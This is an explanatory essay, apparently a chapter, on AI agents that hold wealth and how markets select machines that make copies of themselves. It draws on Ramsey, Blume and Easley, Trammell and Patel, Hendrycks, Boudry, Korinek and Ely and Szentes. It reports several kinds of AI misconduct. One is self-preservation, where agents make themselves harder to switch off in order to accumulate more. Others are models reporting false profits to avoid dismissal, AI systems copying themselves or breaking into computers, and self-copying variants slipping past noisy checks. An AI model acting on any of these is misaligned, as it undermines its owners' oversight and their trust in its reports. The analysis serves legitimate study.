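A smaller starting sum matters less than one might expect. If the shop agent had $50,000 and the world's wealth were $500 trillion, the agent would own one ten-billionth of that wealth. With equal returns, it would need about 750 years to own half.

The others do not necessarily get poorer. If everyone earns 5%, the others' wealth still grows by 0.8% a year. After 224 years they are about six times as rich as at the start, while the patient holder is nearly 6,000 times as rich. If the return fell to 1.01%, as it does in Ramsey's model, the others would lose about 3% of their wealth each year.

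Small yearly losses matter as much as patience. A tax of about 3% a year on the patient holder's wealth would cancel its advantage, since 0.97 × 1.031 is almost exactly 1. Management fees or thefts of the same size would have the same effect. With the higher return of 7%, a loss of nearly 5% a year would be needed to cancel the advantage.

The discount factor of 0.99 is an assumption. Software isn't inherently patient, and Altman's formula for a survival-seeking agent works with any discount factor below 1. An agent must also be able to stick to its plan, and one that forgets its own orders, as Mona did, is unlikely to follow an investment policy for two centuries.

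### A holder that may not last

Ramsey contrasted his immortal families with people who care nothing for their heirs. These people start work with no capital, save while young if the interest rate is high enough, and spend everything before they die. Their lives are too short for any of them to acquire all the capital, and their combined holdings stay constant because the old spend while the young save.

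Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, add a fixed chance of death, d, to each year. A person who cares only about their own lifetime then saves as if their discount factor were

β × (1 − d)

because next year's benefit is worth nothing to someone who doesn't live to receive it. A holder with a factor of 0.99 and a 3% yearly chance of ending behaves as if its factor were 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.96. In the earlier example, that would put it level with everyone else.

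If it cut the chance to 1% a year, raising its expected life from about 33 years to 100, it would behave as if its factor were 0.98. Self-preservation can therefore promote accumulation, because an agent that makes itself harder to switch off has more years to earn returns and a reason to save more in each of them. Even with the chance at 1% a year, the agent would need 333 years to reach half of all wealth, and its chance of lasting that long is less than 4%.

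All this applies to an agent that values only what happens while it is running. An agent whose final goal is the shop's profit, or the number of paperclips in the world, may have no reason to discount for its own end, because the money can still serve that goal afterwards. It should instead discount for the chance that whoever gets the money next will use it for something else. An agent that expects its successor to share its goal can plan centuries ahead even if it will soon be replaced. So for wealth, the continuity of an agent's goal can matter more than the continuity of its process or weights.

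In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, heirs inherit the family fortune, but their patience is random. A patient person accumulates wealth for a lifetime, and eventually an impatient descendant spends it. Patient people are richer on average, but no family ends up with everything. A newer AI model that takes over an agent's account might likewise differ in patience from its predecessor, but an exact copy would have the same discount factor as the original.

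### Why an agent that wants to survive may not get rich

An agent needs some money to survive, but beyond a certain point more money hardly improves its chances. The agent described earlier gains or loses $10 a day and has a $300 reserve. Doubling that reserve would reduce its chance of ever running out from 0.2% to less than 0.001%. If survival is its only goal, it has little reason to want $6 million, unless it expects much larger shocks or can buy protection with the money.

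Spending on protection can cancel the extra growth in wealth that a longer horizon would bring. Suppose the holder with a 3% yearly chance of ending spends 2% of its wealth each year on backup servers, lawyers and security, which reduces the chance to 1%. It can now expect to last three times as long, and it saves more of what remains. But after it pays for the protection, its wealth grows at almost exactly the same rate as before, so the protection doesn't increase its wealth relative to anyone else's.

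Cautious investing similarly reduces the advantage of patience. If the holder with a factor of 0.99 puts everything into very safe assets that earn 2%, while others earn 5%, its wealth grows less than 0.2% a year faster than theirs. Its share of all wealth would then take about 3,900 years to rise from 0.1% to half. If its assets earned less than 1.8%, it would fall behind despite its patience.

Taking too much risk is worse for long-run wealth than taking too little. If a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise, staking everything on each round gives the highest average return, but the first loss leaves the investor with nothing. Staking half each time makes wealth shrink in the long run. Wealth grows fastest, by about 2% a round, when the investor stakes 20% of it each time. The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, gives this figure. An agent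 strongly averse to losing its reserve would stake less than 20%, and its wealth would grow more slowly.

Firms face a related conflict. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms that aim to maximise the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm caps its reserves and pays the rest to its owners, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The policies that give a firm the best chance of surviving differ from those that maximise its expected profit. A self-funding agent with no owners to pay could keep a larger reserve and might well outlast more profitable rivals without ever becoming important.

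A holder might also come to want wealth for its own sake. Tsukahara's *A note on Ramsey's conjecture with AK technology* studies households that value owning capital as well as spending, in an economy where capital doesn't become less productive as it accumulates. If capital's productivity is low, the most impatient household may eventually own all of it, whereas Ramsey expected the most patient one to. Patience reliably predicts who accumulates wealth only if holders want it purely for what it will buy later.

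### Accurate beliefs

Holders also gain or lose wealth by being right or wrong about the future. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a single score, which they call a survival index:

survival index = log β − belief error

The belief error is Σ p × log(p/q), where p is the true probability of each possible event and q is the probability the holder assigns to it. It is zero if the holder is right about every probability. Any holder with a lower index than another holder vanishes, meaning that its consumption shrinks towards zero.

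Suppose that holders bet once a year on an event with a true probability of 50%. The impatient holder, with a discount factor of 0.96, knows the probability and has an index of −0.041. The patient holder, with a discount factor of 0.99, believes the probability is 60%. Its index is −0.030, which is higher, so its patience makes up for its mistake. If it believed the probability was 65%, its index would be −0.057 and its share of wealth would shrink towards zero.

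Frequent trading makes accuracy much more important, because the advantage of patience grows once a year, while a wrong belief costs something on every bet. When the same two holders bet every day, the patient one loses in the long run if it believes the probability is even 51%. A trading agent that makes thousands of decisions a year could therefore be extremely patient and still lose its money to an impatient person with slightly better forecasts.

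In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove that in a broad class of economies, discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives. Attitudes to risk make no difference, which seems to conflict with what the Kelly rule implies about caution. But the Kelly rule determines who wins among investors who all save the same share of their wealth. Investors in Blume and Easley's economies also choose how much to save, so a cautious one can make up for low returns by spending less.

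The proof requires complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. Without them, accurate investors may lose. For example, if over-optimistic investors push up share prices, a well-informed investor may reasonably decide that shares are a poor deal and spend more now instead. The optimists then save more and end up with the wealth. The proof also assumes an economy of limited size, and Blume and Easley warn that its conclusions may fail if the economy grows too quickly, so they may not hold in a future of very fast growth driven by AI.

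Real investors must learn the probabilities as they go. *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of learner. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible theories of the market and shifts its confidence between them as evidence arrives. A no-regret learner has no theory, but adjusts its investments so that it eventually does almost as well as the best fixed strategy would have done, on average per round.

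If the Bayesian's list of theories is finite and includes the true one, the Bayesian drives the no-regret learner out of the market. The no-regret learner's average shortfall shrinks to zero, but its total shortfall keeps growing, so its share of wealth also shrinks to zero. But if every theory on the list is slightly wrong, the Bayesian loses to any no-regret learner. The same happens to a Bayesian that makes tiny random errors in weighing new evidence against old. So a clever, patient AI investor that is very nearly right may still be driven out of the market if its errors persist while a rival's shrink.

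### When capital no longer needs workers

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, applies this kind of reasoning to a future in which AI and robots can do all work. It begins with Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulation by the rich tended to correct itself. When the rich bought more hammers, there were too few hands to use them all, so each hammer earned less and each worker earned more.

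Full automation would end this correction, because robots could use the additional hammers. Capital would then stay productive however much accumulated, and nearly all income would go to its owners. Trammell and Patel conclude that the world would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, invest in the most Kelly-like way and are best able to commit themselves and their heirs to continuing to do so. A family that spent its fortune could never rebuild it, because it would have no wages to save from.

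Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households already own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1%. Ordinary savers can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Partly for this reason, Trammell and Patel expect large investors to keep earning higher returns. In the example above, an advantage of two percentage points cut the time to reach half of all wealth by 85 years.

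Most of the essay is about human owners, but two of its points apply directly to funds that software controls. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI agents may be able to commit to a policy, such as never spending more than 1% a year, much more easily than people can. They also expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and trusts that spend slowly. American foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly limit their growth if interest rates were many times higher. A foundation that followed an agent's advice could become a very patient holder of wealth without the agent owning anything.

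The economics newsletter Economic Forces disputes the premise that workers' share of income will fall to zero, and also the conclusion that a worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only remedy. Its article *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) argues that the debate conflates several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Wear matters because accumulation would stop, as it does in Ramsey's model, if the extra output from one more machine fell below the cost of replacing worn-out ones. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30% of their value each year. Their conclusion holds only if the output from additional machines continues to cover the cost of replacing them, however many there are.

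The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a different objection in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. He thinks that AI systems, rather than the descendants of today's rich, will probably end up owning the capital. Fast technological change creates new kinds of asset, and AI systems would know better than people which of these were worth owning. This applies Blume and Easley's point about beliefs to a market in which one side judges assets better than the other. Kulveit also doubts that people could keep political power once states no longer needed them as workers, soldiers or officials.

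His prediction depends on who keeps the gains, because an AI system with superior forecasts may be investing on someone's behalf. If it passes the gains to that person, the people with the best AI advisers get rich. The human share of wealth falls towards zero only if AI systems keep the gains, through legal ownership or through the kinds of practical control that a wallet or a company without members might provide. The theory of market selection does not determine which of these will happen.

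The scenario is conjecture, and Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows from Piketty's model rather than predicting when full automation will arrive. Given their premises, it is hard to avoid concluding that patient owners grow richer relative to others, since the arithmetic is the same as in the example with two discount factors. The doubtful premise is that property rights will last long enough for this to happen.

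### What has broken up fortunes so far

Great fortunes have seldom lasted for the centuries that this arithmetic requires. A fortune breaks up when it is divided among heirs, not simply because its owner dies. Over a 30-year generation, the wealth of the holder with a factor of 0.99 grows about 2.5 times relative to everyone else's. If the holder were a person who left the money equally to three children, each child would have a smaller share of the world's wealth than the parent started with. A fund that software controls doesn't have to be divided.

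Heirs also spend. For centuries, some landowners used entails to stop heirs from selling the family estate, but most Western countries abolished entails one to two hundred years ago. Trammell and Patel note that families can again set up trusts that limit how quickly descendants may spend. They think that in an automated economy, only spending sprees would limit how long family fortunes last.

This leaves out much of history. Bad investments have ruined many fortunes, and the results on market selection suggest they would ruin many AI holders too, though perhaps not those that forecast most accurately. Governments and wars have destroyed other fortunes. In Krugman's *Talking Again With Gabriel Zucman*, Zucman, an economist who studies inequality, says extreme wealth had largely disappeared after the Second World War, following the shocks of the first half of the century. Those shocks included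 two wars, a depression, inflation and steep taxes, and an infinitely patient investor would have suffered from them as much as anyone else.

Organisations that don't die have been especially tempting targets for confiscation. The Knights Templar, a religious order that Trammell and Patel mention as big investors of their day, had no children to divide or squander their property. In 1307 the king of France, who owed them money, had their members in France arrested, and the pope dissolved the order five years later. Henry VIII similarly took the property of England's monasteries. If a government needed money, few people would defend a rich owner that pays no heirs, employs few people and has no vote.

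Even a small risk of expropriation adds up over such long periods. A patient holder with a 0.5% chance each year of losing everything has only about a one in three chance of lasting the 224 years it needs. The risk does less to stop patient holders as a group. If thousands of them each faced it independently, the survivors would still own half of everything after roughly 270 years. Confiscation would hold the whole group back only if it took about 3% of their wealth a year or hit them all at once, as a war or a change of law might.

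### The harm done by a holder that never spends

A machine could own half the world's wealth without halving what everyone else has to live on, because people live on what they consume, and an owner that never spends consumes nothing. If a miser owns shares in a shoe company, its factories still make shoes for other people. The economist John Cochrane makes the underlying point in an argument against wealth taxes, *Wealth tax equilibrium accounting* (2026). He says that unspent wealth is capital that produces things for people to consume, so turning it into consumption destroys that capital.

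If the miser holds only money, the effect on others is smaller still. Suppose the agent with the $8,000 wallet never spends the money. The shop's owner has suffered a loss, but the rest of the economy has as much milk, labour and electricity as before. If the agent had earned the money by doing useful work, everyone else would be slightly better off, because they would have the benefit of its work and it would have bought nothing from them in return.

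Cochrane's point is strongest when extra capital raises wages, as it does in Ramsey's model. If machines did all the work, people without capital might gain little from more of it, because they would have no wages to spend on the goods it produced. The miser's saving would then mainly benefit the other owners, unless someone gave part of the output away.

Some assets also give their holder control over things other people need, even if the holder never sells or consumes anything. Land is the simplest case. At the price Trammell and Patel give for pasture in Montana, about $920 an acre, $8,000 would buy nearly nine acres. If a company that an agent controls bought that land and left it empty, ranchers would have that much less pasture. People can build another factory if someone buys the first, but they can't produce more land.

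Energy is a similar case, except that the supply can grow. An agent that pays for its own computing uses electricity and chips that others could have used, even if it records the payment as an investment. A holder that supposedly never spends but runs a million servers is therefore a very large consumer.

Shares usually carry votes. A holder with more than half of a company's votes can normally choose its directors, and through them decide what the company makes, whom it employs and which politicians it supports. The holder can do this without selling any shares or spending any dividends. Trammell and Patel accept that concentrated ownership of capital would bring a worrying concentration of political and military power even if it had no effect on incomes, and Zucman sees a basic conflict between extreme wealth and democracy.

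No one can be sure that a holder that has never spent its wealth will never start. A holder of half the world's wealth could buy up land, energy or influence at any time, and people who depend on those things may defer to it long before it does. A fund whose rules prevented it from voting its shares, buying land or suddenly increasing its spending would be much less dangerous than an equally large fund without those limits.

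## What markets do with machines that favour making more machines

A patient owner gains on other owners by saving more. A kind of machine can also gain on other kinds through selection, if people or other machines copy it more often or scrap it less often.

### Selection without a wish to survive

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that selection requires. Individuals must differ, pass their differences on, and leave more or fewer successors because of them.

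Suppose a thousand shops use AI agents. Half of the agents renew their hosting contracts early, and 1% of these stop running each month. The other half renew at the last minute, and 5% of them stop each month because a payment fails or arrives late. Whenever an agent stops, the shop's owner replaces it with a copy of a randomly chosen working agent. The ratio of early to late renewers then grows each month by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. Early renewers make up 82% of the agents after three years and 92% after five, although no agent has a goal about survival and no owner has thought about renewal dates.

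Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, produced a similar effect with a real language model. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token it generated.

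The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero and replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a top earner's. Nobody told the agents about the money, and they had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not have been trying to stay in business.

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes, but fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, where the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. The prompts that spread in the second market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". That market didn't penalise accuracy, but the model is much worse at large multiplications when it doesn't write out its working. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy didn't fall, so rewording the prompts doesn't by itself explain the drop.

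At first, an average agent in the market that charged for tokens lost 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, it lost 60 units a round and would have lasted until the seventeenth. Selection had more than tripled its expected life while making it nearly useless to customers. This could happen because the market paid for unchecked answers, which is unusual for arithmetic but common enough for work such as research summaries.

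### Breeding and natural selection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will make AI systems selfish, meaning they will spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* and reject its conclusion.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because there will be many different systems, developers will base new ones on old ones, and some will spread more than others. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and produces altruism only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between partners who can repay each other. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances will exist between people and far more capable machines. He also expects companies to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, while supervising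 them less. A shop whose agent quietly breaks small rules may undercut one whose agent obeys them all, and other owners will then copy the rule-breaking agent.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, and many breeds are docile as a result. The traits that selection favours therefore depend on who controls reproduction and what they want. So far, people have decided which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and most of them want obedient ones. Human control doesn't make the systems safe, because some people breed fighting dogs and an army may want a lethal machine.

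Competition needn't undermine safety either. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate the whole industry. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well than they understand aircraft. But they point out that breeders shaped plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

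They make one large exception, which is that if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money, natural selection could make them selfish and hard to switch off. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry considers this a sounder worry than instrumental convergence, because natural selection is known to produce selfish creatures, while the argument for instrumental convergence depends on disputed assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related.

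The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this exception is closer than Boudry does. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their argument that breeders chose farm animals for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which narrows the gap that lets people stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ability creates a wish to dominate, but a weaker one to Müller and his colleagues, whose point is that a more capable system is harder to control if it does develop unwanted traits.

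They also object that developers are only the first to select. Platforms may later favour agents that hold people's attention or evade filters, and hostile users may favour those that carry out attacks well. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, by many people with different tastes, and that this variety makes AI systems less likely to all develop in the same direction.

The arithmetic experiment suggests a difficulty for Boudry's side even if nobody has bad intentions. Breeders also get traits that accompany the ones they choose. An owner who keeps the agents that finish their tasks most reliably might also be keeping those that most resist interruption. Nobody has shown that these traits go together, but an owner who looked only at completed tasks wouldn't notice if they did.

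Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* argues that a language model in use gains nothing by deceiving people, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That is largely true of a chatbot answering a single question, but less true of an agent running a shop if the owner will copy its prompt to ten new branches when the accounts look good. The models that reported false profits to avoid dismissal were in roughly this position, and if owners believe such reports, agents that produce them will spread.

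Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that unsupervised copying is becoming possible. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution didn't produce this behaviour. Natural selection also requires the copies to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread. Boudry expects any systems that did escape to end up in a long contest with defenders, as computer viruses have, but he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

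### An economy with two kinds of entity

Each running copy of an AI system needs electricity, chips and space for servers, whether people breed these systems or lose control of their copying. Economists normally treat a person's food as consumption, the purpose of the economy, and a machine's electricity as a cost of production. The economist Anton Korinek drops this distinction in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), describing both people and machines as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply services such as labour.

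His basic equation is

Xₕ + Xₘ = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

The left side is everything that humans (h) and machines (m) absorb. The right side is what the economy produces from human labour Lₕ, machine labour Lₘ and a factor T that nobody can make more of, such as land. Aₕ and Aₘ measure how productive each kind of labour is. The human and machine populations then grow or shrink, each according to its own rule.

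Korinek uses the term "absorption frontier" for the combinations of human and machine numbers that the economy can sustain. Its position depends on whether a machine adds more to output than it absorbs. Suppose people produce 100 units of output a year without machines, and each machine absorbs 1 unit a year. If each machine adds only 0.6 units, ten machines raise output to 106 and absorb 10, which leaves 96 for people, so machines and people compete. If each machine adds 1.5 units, ten machines raise output to 115, which leaves 105 for people, so both benefit.

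Land and energy limit how long this mutual benefit can last. The first machines get the best sites and the cheapest power, and each later one has less to work with. If the tenth machine adds 1.5 units and the ten-thousandth adds 0.6, more machines help people at first and later take resources from them. Korinek identifies this scarcity as the danger to humanity. If machines can earn more from an acre or a kilowatt-hour than people can, they or their owners will outbid people for it, and the cost of growing food will rise.

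The frontier shows only which combinations are possible, and which one occurs depends on who commands resources. Machines might gain resources within the system of property rights, through their initial endowments, higher productivity or greater patience. They might also gain them outside it, by outwitting people or using force. Korinek gives the example of computer viruses, which use computing power that someone else has paid for.

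One end of the frontier has machines and no people. Firms in such an economy would still have customers because they can sell to each other. A mine can sell ore to a chip factory, which can sell chips to a power company, which can sell electricity to the mine. This can continue as long as machines do the work and together produce at least what they use up. Korinek concludes that a machine-only economy is possible, and notes that absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness or a soul.

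This shows that such an economy is possible, not that ours is heading towards one. Korinek lists some developments that would fit the rise of machines as economic agents, including expensive land in Silicon Valley and the falling share of income that goes to workers. An article from the Darden School of Business adds the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. But a server farm that streams films uses electricity to entertain people. Spending on machines could be equally high whether they served people or mainly helped to produce more machines. To know which is happening, we need to know how much of the machines' output people end up consuming.

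### A market in machines that copy themselves

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that has circulated since 2023, build a model around exactly this division of output. It has three goods: machines, electricity and a consumption good. People own the firms and the electricity, and the supply of electricity is fixed at 1 unit per generation. In each generation:

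1. A firm buys a machine, which will wear out by the end of the generation.
2. The firm decides how much electricity to give it.
3. The machine's software uses the first h units of output to make copies of the machine, with the same software inside.
4. The machine turns whatever output is left into consumption goods.
5. The firm sells the copies and the consumption goods.

The machines differ only in the number h. People can't rewrite the software, but they can always unplug a machine, which is more control than they have in many stories about runaway AI.

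A simple formula shows how this works. Let H units of machines, sharing the 1 unit of electricity, produce a total of

F(H,1) = 4H/(1 + H)

This relaxes one of the model's technical conditions, that the first machine be infinitely productive, but the results below don't depend on that condition.

To keep the number of machines constant, the economy must use H units of output for replacements, which leaves 4H/(1 + H) − H for people. The amount left for people is largest when H is 1. Output is then 2, of which 1 replaces machines and 1 is for people to consume. If H is 3, output rises to 3, but replacing the machines takes all of it and leaves people with nothing.

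In the good outcome, every machine has an h of 1, so it makes one copy of itself and one unit of consumption goods. A machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of consumption goods all cost 1. The firm spends 2 and receives 2, so it breaks even, as firms do in the standard theory of perfect competition.

Now a copying error produces one machine in a million with an h of 1.1, and nobody can detect the difference. This variant makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of consumption goods. Its owner still receives 2 and has no reason to unplug it. The variants increase by 10% a generation while the original machines only replace themselves, so the two are equally common when

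1.1ᵗ = 1,000,000

which gives t = 145 generations. People would have little warning. If all machines continue to share the electricity equally, consumption is still 0.99 units after 120 generations. It is down to 0.56 after 145 and 0.11 after 150, and then approaches zero. Each variant tries to make only 10% more copies than the original, but the growing number of machines spreads the electricity so thinly that each can barely replace itself.

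People might scrap the surplus machines rather than power them all. If scrapping were free and only the variants remained, consumption would settle at 0.90. But the next error might produce a machine that made 1.2 copies, which would spread in the same way. Even with scrapping, consumption would fall to 0.34 once machines made 2 copies each, and to zero at 4 copies, the most that a machine could make with any amount of electricity. In this example, scrapping replaces one collapse with a series of smaller losses. Ely and Szentes also say that free disposal would leave their conclusions essentially unchanged.

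### What buyers can see

Prices can prevent this by making excessive copying unprofitable, but whether they do depends on what buyers know about a machine. Ely and Szentes prove a result for each of three cases. They call an outcome stable if no small group of variant machines can multiply faster than the machines already in use.

When buyers can see exactly how each machine's software behaves, every possible market outcome is efficient and at least one is stable. In the stable outcome, buyers pay nothing for a machine with an h above 1. The owner of a variant with an h of 1.1 then earns only 0.9 from its consumption goods but still pays 1 for electricity, so the owner unplugs it and it makes no copies. Transparency alone doesn't stop the variant, which would still spread if buyers could see the difference but paid 1 for every machine anyway.

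When buyers can't tell machines apart, the market can reach either the good outcome or the bad one, in which nothing is consumed, but only the bad one is stable. Any machine that makes slightly more copies can spread in the good outcome. In the bad outcome, each machine has only enough electricity to make one copy, so no other kind of machine can spread. Giving one machine more electricity doesn't help, because its software uses any extra output for more copies. A machine that made consumption goods first would be very valuable, but buyers couldn't identify it.

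In the third and most realistic case, people buying a machine first see a signal, with some random error, of how many copies its maker produced. Ely and Szentes prove that however small the error, the only stable outcome is the one in which people consume nothing. This is the most surprising result, because an accurate signal would seem to work almost as well as full transparency.

To see why, suppose that the signal can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with larger errors becoming steadily rarer until they vanish at 0.1. An original machine produces signals between 0.9 and 1.1, so buyers can be sure that something is wrong only if they see a signal above 1.1. Suppose also that they scrap every copy that comes with such a signal. The variant that makes 1.1 copies is caught half the time, so its line shrinks. But a variant that makes 1.01 copies is caught only when the error is above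 0.09, which happens 0.5% of the time. The average number of its copies that survive is

1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005

so it spreads. Halving the size of a deviation halves the advantage in copying but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter. Some deviation is therefore always small enough to pay off, and further small deviations can follow.

The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes, which depends heavily on how accurate the signals are. If the variant gains 0.5% a generation on the originals, it needs about 2,800 generations to go from one in a million to matching them, compared with 145 when nobody can detect anything. If the signals were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading variant would need about 276,000 generations. That is more than 750 years at one generation a day, or about six months at one a minute, which is conceivable for software but not for factories.

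The result also depends on how the errors in the signals are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error changes smoothly, so the largest errors are extremely rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 variant 5% of the time. If they scrapped every suspicious machine, the variant's line would then shrink by about 4% a generation. The result therefore holds for arbitrarily accurate signals of a certain kind, which includes many realistic ones.

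### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that a machine installs its own software in everything it makes, and that buyers can't compare one machine's software with another's. The same AI system is unlikely to meet both assumptions. If machines copy their code exactly, a buyer can compare each copy with an approved original and detect any altered digit, even if nobody understands what the code does. Doing this routinely would stop the variants in the example.

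The check is useless if machines train new systems instead of copying themselves, which is one of the cases Ely and Szentes have in mind. Every new system would then differ from its predecessor, and most of the differences would be harmless. But as Salib argues about self-improving AI, a system trained by another may not end up with the same goals, so a tendency to make too many copies might disappear after a few generations. The danger the model describes is greatest when new systems differ enough to make comparison useless but still reliably inherit the tendency.

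Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single signal and keep no records. Error in that signal can hide a difference of 0.01 in one generation, but it would mostly average out over several hundred generations. A testing company that tracked each line of machines could therefore detect variants that individual buyers miss, unless new variants appeared faster than it could collect results.

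The model, however, has no testing companies, regulators, courts or engineers. People can respond only through prices and the supply of electricity. They can't ban a type of machine, require its maker to submit it for testing or put an old version back into service. In the bad outcome, people hand over all their electricity and get nothing in return. A real government would presumably intervene long before then, although in the example consumption is still nearly normal 25 generations before the variants match the originals.

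These omissions limit the conclusion, but Ely and Szentes still show that buyers who reject every system that looks suspicious can lose ground to systems that don't. So even if people breed AI systems by weeding out those that show signs of selfishness, as Boudry and Friederich expect, this may not protect them. Müller and colleagues similarly argue in *Reply to Boudry* that developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

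*An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter by Hadfield and Koh (2025), warns that if AI agents do people's shopping, their mistakes could also make prices a less reliable guide to what people want. Mistakes can cancel out if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent, but thousands of agents running on the same model may well make the same mistake. Those agents might then pay full price for machines that people would have refused to buy.

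### When copying is a choice

The variants in Ely and Szentes's model spread because of an error, and nothing in them calculates whether another copy would be worthwhile. In *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, Vallier (2025) studies "strategic replicators", which do make this calculation. A strategic replicator is a line of copies that outlasts its individual copies. It has goals and a way of making decisions, controls a budget of resources such as computing power, and can start or stop copies. Some process also gives more capacity to lines that perform better, and Vallier usually measures performance by return on computing.

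For example, the shop agent might run one copy to order stock and another to answer customers, and start ten more before Christmas if they would pay for themselves. In the simplest version of such a process, a line's share of computing power changes according to

next share = present share × (own return / average return)

Suppose two lines of machines each start with half the computing and spend all their earnings on more of it. If one earns $1.20 for every dollar of computing and the other earns $1.00, the first has 86% of the total after ten rounds.

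Which lines such a process favours depends on where their returns come from. If the returns come from customers who check the work, lines spread by being useful, much as in breeding. But a line that can raise its measured return by misreporting results, or by selling mainly to copies of itself, can spread without being useful to anyone. Vallier's general results concern which lines survive and don't guarantee that the survivors benefit people.

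Vallier also proves that if nothing restricts how systems change their own goals, the rules of selection and the way they replicate, they can escape any stable arrangement. This is not very surprising, since an arrangement can hardly bind a system that can rewrite every part of it. More usefully, the result implies that giving a system good goals at the start isn't enough, because keeping those goals requires limits on what it can change.

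Another of his theorems is that no voting system can both meet certain standard conditions of fairness and prevent participants from gaining influence by copying themselves. Suppose ten shops share a warehouse and their agents vote on how to divide the space. If each copy has a vote, an agent that starts eleven copies of itself can outvote the other nine. The shops could give each owner one vote instead, but they would then have to find out which copies belong to whom.

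## Rules proposed for AI systems that control assets

Lawyers, economists and companies have proposed many rules for AI agents. These rules would change who pays when an agent does harm, what it may own, how much it may hold, or how people may stop it. One proposal is to register every agent under its owner's name. If the ten shops had to do this, they could count votes by owner and ignore the copies.

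### Who pays for the harm

At present, people and companies are held responsible for what their software does. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability claim proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

Liability gives an owner a reason to supervise. Suppose the shop agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss. If the owner would have to pay for that loss, spending up to $5,000 a year to prevent it is worthwhile. A careful owner would look into a stalled handover or an odd hosting contract early, while the agent is still easy to stop.

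One option in *An Economy of AI Agents* is to register every contract-making agent to a person or company that is legally accountable for all the agent's actions. AI agents have no equivalent of the systems long used to identify people and companies. The state of Qin, in what is now China, imposed surnames in the fourth century BC so that it could tax people, and companies today must register before they can sue or be sued.

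The difficulty is the word "all". Few legal systems make people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Under ordinary agency law, an owner is liable only for acts within the authority the owner gave or appeared to give. An instruction such as "go make $1 million", the example in *An Economy of AI Agents*, sets almost no limits on that authority. Legislators could make owners liable regardless of fault, but an owner such as a shopkeeper would then pay for behaviour that came from the developer's training and that the owner could not have detected.

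In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt treats AI agents as a new case of an old problem: a principal can't watch everything an agent does. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and punishment. Kolt doubts that they will work well on software that acts at great speed and scale, for reasons nobody can interpret. A monthly review of the accounts might catch a dishonest shop manager, but an AI agent can make thousands of payments between reviews. Kolt wants new technical and legal systems that make agents visible to outsiders and settle who is liable for them.

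The law could also require a human controller, just as British company law already requires a human director. This would formally rule out Bayern's company without members, but a founder could pay someone to hold the title and do nothing. To prevent this, the law would need to give the controller real power to overrule the software and make the controller personally liable for failing to use that power.

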